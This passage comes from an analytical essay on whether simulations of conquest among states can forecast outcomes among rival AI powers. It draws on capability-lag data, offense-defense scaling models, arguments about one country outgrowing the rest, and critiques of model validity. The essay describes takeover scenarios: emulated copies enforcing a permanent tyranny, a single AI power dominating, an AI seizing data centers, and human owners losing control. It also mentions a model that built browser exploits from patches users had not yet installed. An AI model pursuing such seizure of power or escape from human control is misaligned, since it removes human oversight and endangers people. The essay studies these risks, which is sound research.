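The example has only two powers. With three powers of 100 units each, the attacker would be left with 10 units, plus whatever it could salvage from its victim, while the third power would still have 100. If both then grew at the same rate, the attacker would never catch up. So indifference to losses is most dangerous when only two powers remain. All sides could also lose less in war, since Bressler and colleagues expect wars to be smaller and quicker when attack has a large advantage.

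### Whether a large AI power would break up

Large polities in the models by Turchin and Bennett eventually break up, in one of them partly because rulers die.

A superorganism has no succession crisis, because a saved copy doesn't age. Shulman points out that it could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies of one loyal individual, perhaps with a copy assigned to watch each of the other residents. These copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. If no territory can secede, conquest can only reduce the number of powers, as in the simplest models.

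Competition might still split such a group. Shulman expects rivals to alter their emulations to gain productivity, even if the changes might cause insanity or different values. That pressure would ease once one power controlled everything. In Turchin's early model, by contrast, an empire loses its cohesion when it has no enemies left. An AI empire could therefore be more stable after total victory, when the simulated agrarian empires were most likely to break up. But because its copies would be alike, whatever corrupted one could probably corrupt them all.

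### How far behind a rival can fall

In Geosim, a state becomes likely to attack at a superiority of about 2.2 to 1. Growth rates offer a rough way to apply this threshold to AI. If two actors follow the same exponential growth path, one later than the other, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. That advantage reaches 2.2 to 1 when the rival trails by about 1.14 doubling times.

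The research group Epoch AI publishes two relevant growth rates. The first, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), is for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. If an actor's capacity doubled every nine months, its rival would have to trail by about ten months. The second, from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), is an estimate for the capacity to run AI agents. At that rate, a lag of about six months would be enough. Epoch AI also reports that chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and at that rate a lag of just over five months would have been enough.

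The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives an idea of how long AI methods take to spread. Raschka measured how much earlier the best public closed model had first matched each open model's score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), made a similar comparison for hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a wider gap on benchmarks with private data than on public ones. The table converts these lags into the advantage a leader would have if capacity followed the same timing.

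| Measure of lag | Lag | Advantage, nine-month doubling | Advantage, 4.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model | 93 days | 1.3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Amazon Ergo, best US open model | 177 days | 1.6 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Cyber skills | 6–7 months | 1.6–1.7 to 1 | 2.1–2.4 to 1 |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 1.9–2.2 to 1 | 2.8–3.6 to 1 |

Most of these lags fall short of the threshold at the slower pace, but several reach it at the faster one. Small differences in lag also greatly change the chance of an attack. At 4.6-fold growth, Cederman's formula gives a leader that is considering an attack about a one in 2,000 chance of attacking a rival five months behind, and a 99 percent chance if the rival is seven months behind.

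Nobody has measured the 2.2 threshold for AI. Cederman chose it to produce a lively system of territorial states. He also used a threshold of 3 to 1, which would raise the necessary lags to about 14 and 9 months.

The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, far above the threshold, but this capacity doesn't necessarily give it the power to conquer China. A lag in test scores measures how quickly others learn to build a similar model, not how much hardware they have to run it on.

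The calculation is more useful for showing how growth changes the value of a lead. Shulman, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, considers an economy of emulations that doubles every few weeks or less. If capacity doubled every two weeks, the leader would have 2.2 times the capacity of a rival 16 days behind. Rivals who copy methods quickly can preserve a balance of power only if their lag shrinks along with the doubling time.

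### When attackers and defenders both scale up

In the Geosim experiments, the offense-defense balance stays fixed or changes once. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how it changes as both sides invest more. Their question is especially relevant to AI because running more copies is a cheap way to scale up an existing ability.

Their model of hacking concerns software with N undiscovered flaws. An attacker with effort A and a defender with effort D search at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found, so it can expect

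min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable flaws. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, the defender will on average know half of the attacker's five. That leaves 2.5.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's similar invasion model, a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of force. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can.

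| Investment by each side | Usable flaws | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, equal growth first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps, and then the defender, who eventually closes them all. After that, the ratio of the two sides' strength no longer matters, so a defender that has found all ten flaws is safe even from an attacker with a hundred times its effort. A small state can't achieve that kind of safety under the contest formulas in most conquest models. If AI conflict works like these two models instead, several powers of very different sizes could coexist after a dangerous middle period.

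The result depends on whether the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that full coverage is possible against missiles, because interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its missile, and both sides fire the same number, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten. They think full coverage is more plausible with defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, but far from certain.

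Hacking may not fit the simple model either. New software brings new flaws, so a defender has to find them faster than programmers add them. In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defender knows about it, but in practice users have to install the repair first. Bogaart and colleagues report an experiment in which the open-weight AI model GLM 5.3 worked backward from repairs that hadn't yet reached Firefox users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

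Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. This overlap seems likely if both sides use copies of similar models.

### Whether one power would outgrow the rest

An AI power might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output. If countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI systems and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could turn output directly into more labor, which would produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise with the size of its economy.

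In Forethought's formula, output at time t is Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), where Y<sub>0</sub> is the starting output and k is a constant. If a leader starts with 60 units and its rival with 40, then by the time the leader's output has grown 2.4-fold, it is 2.2 times the rival's. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes this outcome harder to reach because the relevant economy is then the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader needs more than half of world output, as in the coalition models of Niou and Ordeshook. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent if AI helped it as much as the industrial revolution helped Britain. It also notes that the United States and its allies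 together already have more than half.

Members of a winning bloc might hesitate to outgrow the other states, because the bloc could later split in the same way. If 51 equal partners outgrew 49 others, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25. The same fear protects the third state in Wagner's game. Forethought doubts that this fear would be enough here, because a shared ideology or AI-enforced commitments could hold the bloc together.

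The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, and a leader that wants to profit from its AI has to sell it abroad. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop that spread. It thinks a single company is less likely to succeed, but still considers this a real possibility.

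Evidence from 2026 so far supports the objection about diffusion. Raschka found that several major open-weight models were only about two to six months behind when they came out. The hardware lead has also shifted. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites used by different companies have held the record in turn.

These lags might grow once AI systems do most of the research, because fewer people would know the secrets and be able to leak them. Longer lags would help a leader most when growth was fastest.

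Every contender also depends on equipment that it can't copy the way it can copy software. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

No country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, a loss that a leader might accept in exchange for lasting dominance. An economy that doubles every week would recover in 11 days, while one that doubles every year would need about 19 months, giving its rivals much more time to respond.

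## How much these models can show about rival AI systems

People use simulated state systems for four purposes, and some of these demand much more evidence than others.

| Purpose | What it requires | Which models qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that an outcome is possible | One run of a correct program | Most of them |
| Showing which way a parameter pushes | Many runs, and the same direction under other settings and in other programs | A few results, such as the effect of costly war in EARTH |
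| Explaining a past case | A match with data the modeler didn't use, and rival explanations that match less well | Turchin's and the fractured-land model, in part |
| Giving the probability of a future case | A tested model, parameter values for that case, and a record of earlier forecasts | None |

A single simulation run can refute a general claim, such as that balances of power form automatically. But it shows only that its outcome follows from the program's rules. That outcome is a possible future for AI systems only if those rules could hold for them.

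Claims about the direction of an effect are more useful for AI, because they can be right even if every number in the model is wrong. In EARTH, the state system was more likely to last when war used up more resources. Heavier losses leave an attacker with less to gain, which is a reason to expect the same elsewhere. The effect of stronger defense is much less settled, since it helped a single power take over in Cederman's early model but preserved peace in the two-state model by Bressler and colleagues.

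### Why none of them gives a probability

Cusack and Stoll's regression produces probabilities, but applying them to AI gives results that depend on what one already believes about AI, which EARTH cannot show. With no collective-security states, the estimated chance that a system lasts is 0.42 for middle values, 0.63 if war costs twice as much and 0.22 if states grow at different rates. Someone who is 80 percent sure that AI rivals would grow unevenly, and otherwise accepts the middle values, gets a chance of 0.26. Someone who is instead 80 percent sure that war would cost them double gets 0.59 from the same equation.

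Those probabilities are also hard to apply to AI because they cover 1,000 cycles, and a cycle has no fixed length for AI systems. If the danger is the same in every cycle, a system with a 42 percent chance of lasting 1,000 cycles has a 92 percent chance of lasting 100 and about a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. A forecaster who doesn't know how many cycles fit into a decade of AI rivalry could therefore defend almost any probability of a system surviving that decade.

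Researchers also cannot check such a forecast against a record, because they have no collection of past AI rivalries. Meteorologists can check theirs by taking all the days on which they gave a 70 percent chance of rain and counting how many were wet.

### Checking the program and the rules

Researchers have to check that a model's code matches its published description before they compare the model with the world. The printed rules of Axelrod's tribute model and of Turchin's 2013 model both differ from the code, and one printed rule in OrgForms is impossible to satisfy.

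The usual remedy is for another team to write the program again from the description. Axelrod and his colleagues distinguish three standards for judging the result. The two programs can produce identical numbers, though random draws usually prevent this. They can produce statistically indistinguishable results. Or they can match only in direction, so that raising a parameter has the same kind of effect in both. A match in direction is enough to support a claim about direction, but quoting a probability requires the statistical match.

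Duffy's version of EARTH, with simultaneous wars, failed even the weakest standard on some results. Since it also changed a rule, it is better described as a test of whether the findings survive a different assumption. Changing an assumption often reveals more than changing parameter values. The fit of Turchin's model held up across a broad range of parameter values but dropped sharply when Madge and colleagues let states look for weak targets.

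The last test compares the model with data that its builder didn't use. This matters because modelers often adjust a program until it looks right, and readers usually see only the version that worked. Pepinsky warns that after enough adjustments it is almost impossible to tell whether a simulation explains anything. Suppose a wrong model has a 2 percent chance of matching history by luck under any one set of rules. A modeler who tries ten unrelated sets has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one match, and one who tries a hundred has an 87 percent chance.

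Researchers can also check a model's rules, instead of its outcomes, against history. In 1991 Cusack and Stoll looked for balancing behavior in the real state system between 1816 and 1976. This is a sensible test of whether governments act like the power balancers in EARTH, but it can't establish how often balancing preserves a system, because those 160 years contain only one system, which never came under one ruler. The number of independent states also rose severalfold as colonial empires broke up, whereas EARTH has no colonies that could become states.

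Political scientists say a model has "process validity" when its mechanisms match those of the real world. A model without it can still match outcomes, but its forecasts may fail as soon as conditions change. This is the main danger in applying these models to rival AI systems, because most of the conditions would change at once.

### Whose picture of world politics

Pepinsky doubts that modelers know enough to choose the right mechanisms. An engineer can simulate a wing because physicists know how air behaves and agree that only the air and the wing matter. Scholars of international relations still disagree about which actors matter.

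The conquest models are mostly built on the realist position in that dispute. Their actors are unified states that care about power and security. Other scholars would add companies, interest groups, ethnic groups and individual leaders, and some would have democracies behave differently toward one another. Pepinsky argues that such additions bring in different causes of war and peace, rather than just making realism more complicated. Replacing the realist assumptions with liberal ones wouldn't solve the problem, because the results would then depend on liberal theory.

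Cederman had already defended his simulations in his 1997 book by claiming only that they offer "heuristic insights," meaning that they help people reason about complicated processes. A modeler who writes an argument as a program may find a faulty step or learn under what conditions the conclusion holds. Uncertainty about parameters is less of a problem for this purpose, because the modeler can vary them and see what changes.

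Pepinsky accepts that this has some merit but warns against "confusing analogy with analysis". A field of polygons can behave like a state system without showing why real states go to war. Each is right about a different use of the models. Cederman's defense covers claims about what is possible and what follows from given assumptions, but not explanations of particular wars, and certainly not forecasts.

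Pepinsky's objection that the models leave out certain actors is harder to answer for AI than for kingdoms. Companies own today's AI systems and governments regulate those companies, so the missing actors are the ones currently in charge. Starting a simulation with five AI powers under anarchy means assuming that these companies and governments have lost control or stopped mattering.

Pepinsky suggests that modelers state what a simulation is for, rerun it with assumptions from other schools of thought, test simplifications such as the flat map, and let actors make decisions in more complex ways. Some modelers have since done part of this. Johnson and colleagues ran their model on maps without edges, and the language-model games have players that reason and negotiate. Tests of rival theories within one program are still uncommon.

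### What the historical record adds

Many simulations end with one ruler, a result that would seem wrong if rivalry normally produced balances of power. Waltz wrote in 1993 that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so for as long as anyone could tell. Kaufman and colleagues tested this claim on systems that included Assyria and its neighbors, ancient India, Rome and East Asia. They would count it as supported if balances formed, or if states at least responded to a rising power by allying, arming and copying its methods, even if something else overwhelmed their efforts.

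The outcome in their cases was repeatedly hegemony. The reasons they consider for failed balancing go beyond the temptation to leave the fighting to others:

- States may not know which rival is the real danger, and resisting the old leading power can clear the way for a new one.
- A conqueror can buy off members of a coalition, or officials inside a target state.
- Powerful groups inside a threatened state may block the reforms it needs to compete.

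In the older simulations, states misjudge strength, but nobody bribes their officials and no faction resists reform. So even when a conquest model produces hegemony, as happened historically, it may misrepresent the cause.

The simulations and historical cases partly conflict on geography. In the simulations, distance and terrain are among the main limits on conquest, but Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect in their cases. Mountains may have kept the Greeks divided, yet they didn't stop the Medes from uniting mountainous Iran. The Aegean hindered Persia, while Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route. A barrier's effect depends on the technology and organization of those who have to cross it. So AI rivals won't necessarily consolidate just because distance matters less to software.

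*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the balance of power and concludes that they give strong reasons to reject balance as the normal condition of international relations. It also separates whether states try to balance from whether power ends up balanced. Counting the surviving states doesn't answer either question. Ten states can survive in a simulation because none of them finds attack worthwhile, and two AI powers could survive for the same reason without either having tried to restrain the other.

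Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman add a cause that hardly appears in the simulations, which is whether conquerors can make their rule acceptable. They contrast Europe with two successful conquests, by the Ottomans in the Near East and by the Manchus in China and the lands around it. Both conquerors fought with a mix of steppe and settled methods, but according to the summary in King's College London's *Anarchy and Empire*, making their rule acceptable mattered at least as much. They took over existing symbols of empire and presented themselves differently to different audiences, which discouraged hostile coalitions and won them collaborators. Religious and later national divisions made this much harder in Europe.

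In a conquest model, how much a captured province adds to its new ruler's strength usually depends on distance. If Phillips and Sharman are right, it should also depend on whether the people there accept the conqueror. An AI system that took over a data center might not need anyone's acceptance to run copies there. But if people still operated the power stations and chip factories, it would need a good deal of acceptance from them.

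The historical record also doesn't provide a ready starting probability that AI rivals would remain divided. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), a reader's summary of the book by Kaufman and colleagues, reports that overall, balancing played a role only about half of the time. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't imply a 50 percent chance for AI rivals, because the book's hegemonies include cases where many rivals survived. Consecutive decades under one empire are also closer to a single case than to many.

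Scholars also haven't agreed on why some state systems tend toward a balance of power and others toward empire. *Balance of Power vs. Empire in International Relations*, a University of Queensland research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, began from the premise that the field lacks an explanation of when and why each happens. Without one, it is hard to know which features of past systems to use in a forecast about AI.

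### How far one result should move a forecast

A weak model can still be evidence, and the rules of probability give a way to work out how much. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a group of AI rivals is heading for domination by one power. A conquest simulation then ends with one ruler in most of its runs. The forecaster thinks this result had a 0.7 probability of appearing if the rivals are heading for one power, and 0.6 if they aren't. The updated chance is

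(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.35 / 0.65,

or about 54 percent.

These models' results are about equally likely whether or not AI systems are heading for one power, because the modelers wrote their rules with kingdoms in mind. EARTH would have produced the same output in 1994 whatever AI systems do later. Its result is evidence about AI systems only to the extent that the same causes drive rivalry between them and between kingdoms. To raise a forecaster's probability of one power from 50 to 90 percent, a result would have to be nine times as likely in a world heading for one power as in a world that isn't.

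Several results that agree would raise the forecast further only if they were independent. Five independent results of this strength would raise it to about 68 percent, and ten would raise it to 82 percent. If the five came from programs that share the same rules and so would all have given the same answer, the forecast should stay at 54 percent.

The actual models are somewhere in between, and many are closely related. Duffy's program is a version of EARTH. Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer rewrote Cederman's early model, and Cederman co-wrote the one about overconfident states. Even models by unrelated teams tend to assume that the winner of a war adds the loser's land to its own strength. That assumption pushes all of them toward consolidation, so their agreement on it is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models would be.

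The modelers' purposes also affect what they report. Cederman tuned Geosim's base run to have many states, so its 66 surviving states mostly reflect that decision and are weak evidence for persistence.

### The case for using them anyway

Anyone who predicts how AI rivals would behave relies on a model, even if it is unstated. Someone who expects them to balance against a rising leader must assume that they will notice it in time and that enough of them will help. Writing a program requires stating those assumptions explicitly, and other people can then change them. People are also bad at intuiting what simple rules imply, such as how much easier conquest becomes when only a conqueror's neighbors can resist it.

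Forecasters have little better evidence than these models. No group of AI systems has operated under anarchy, historians have only a modest number of state systems to compare, and the proofs from game theory cover worlds simpler than those in the simulations. If all the available evidence is weak, a forecaster should give each piece a small weight instead of ignoring it.

The errors in these models are unlikely to cancel out. Most of the models leave out treaties, mergers and any authority that could intervene, and more runs don't make these omissions matter less. Cusack and Stoll's thousands of runs made the error from chance small but did not reduce errors in the rules, which could be far larger.

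The models also differ enough that readers can find support for whatever they already believe. Someone who expects one AI system to dominate a shared network can cite Axelrod's version without geography, and someone who expects constant turnover can cite Minta Gómez's. People who would question such an opinion if it were put in words may be persuaded when a computer presents it as a probability.

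The objections rule out treating how often an outcome occurs in any of these models as the chance of an AI takeover by one power. They are much weaker against using the models to decide what to watch. For example, it is worth investigating whether help arrives before the party under attack is conquered, even if the question comes only from simulations with unrealistic states.

### What a better model would need

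A model built for AI rivals would need several features that no conquest model combines:

- Owners, governments and groups of copies as separate actors, any of which can change sides
- Hardware in fixed places, which its owner can switch off or wreck, and software that can move
- One setting for how far an actor can attack and another for how far it can send help
- One speed for attacks and another for forming a coalition
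- Hidden abilities, and inspections that sometimes reveal them
- Agreements, mergers and the arrival of new actors

It should also start before anarchy, with people in charge, so that their loss of authority is a possible outcome of a run rather than an assumption.

That would be a lot of rules, but modelers could switch each one on and off to learn which ones matter. Twelve rules give 4,096 combinations, and running each combination 50 times would take 204,800 runs, compared with the 8,100 that Johnson and colleagues did for their main test. That many runs would be feasible with a fast grid model, but probably not with one in which language models make every decision.

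Experiments could supply some of the parameters. To estimate decisiveness, researchers could have two teams of AI agents compete for control of an isolated computer network and give one team twice the computing power of the other. Under Hirshleifer's formula, the team with more computing power should win 67 percent of the contests if decisiveness is 1 and 89 percent if it is 3. Fifty contests would usually be enough to distinguish these two values, but distinguishing 1 from 1.2 would take about a thousand.

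Similar experiments could measure other quantities:

| Quantity in the models | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| Misjudgment of strength | The gap between agents' predicted and actual chances of winning |
| Time to form a coalition | How long other agents take to send effective help after an attack begins |
| Reliability of allies | The share of promised support that arrives |
| Unity of an actor | How often copies with different experiences still pursue the same aims |
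| Hegemony | How much of a rival's dealings with others one agent controls |

Kaufman and colleagues follow the political scientist Michael Doyle in defining hegemony as control over another state's foreign policy, and the last row adapts that definition. With this measure, researchers could detect dominance while every rival still formally exists, which they can't do by counting survivors.

Researchers can rerun a rivalry between groups of AI agents many times, which they can't do with kingdoms. They could use half of the contests to estimate a model's parameters and then check whether the model predicts the other half. They could repeat the test with new rules, or with agents from a different developer. If the model kept passing, its probabilities would be informative about agents of that kind on that kind of network. Applying them outside the laboratory would still require evidence that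 the agents behave the same way on real hardware that people depend on.
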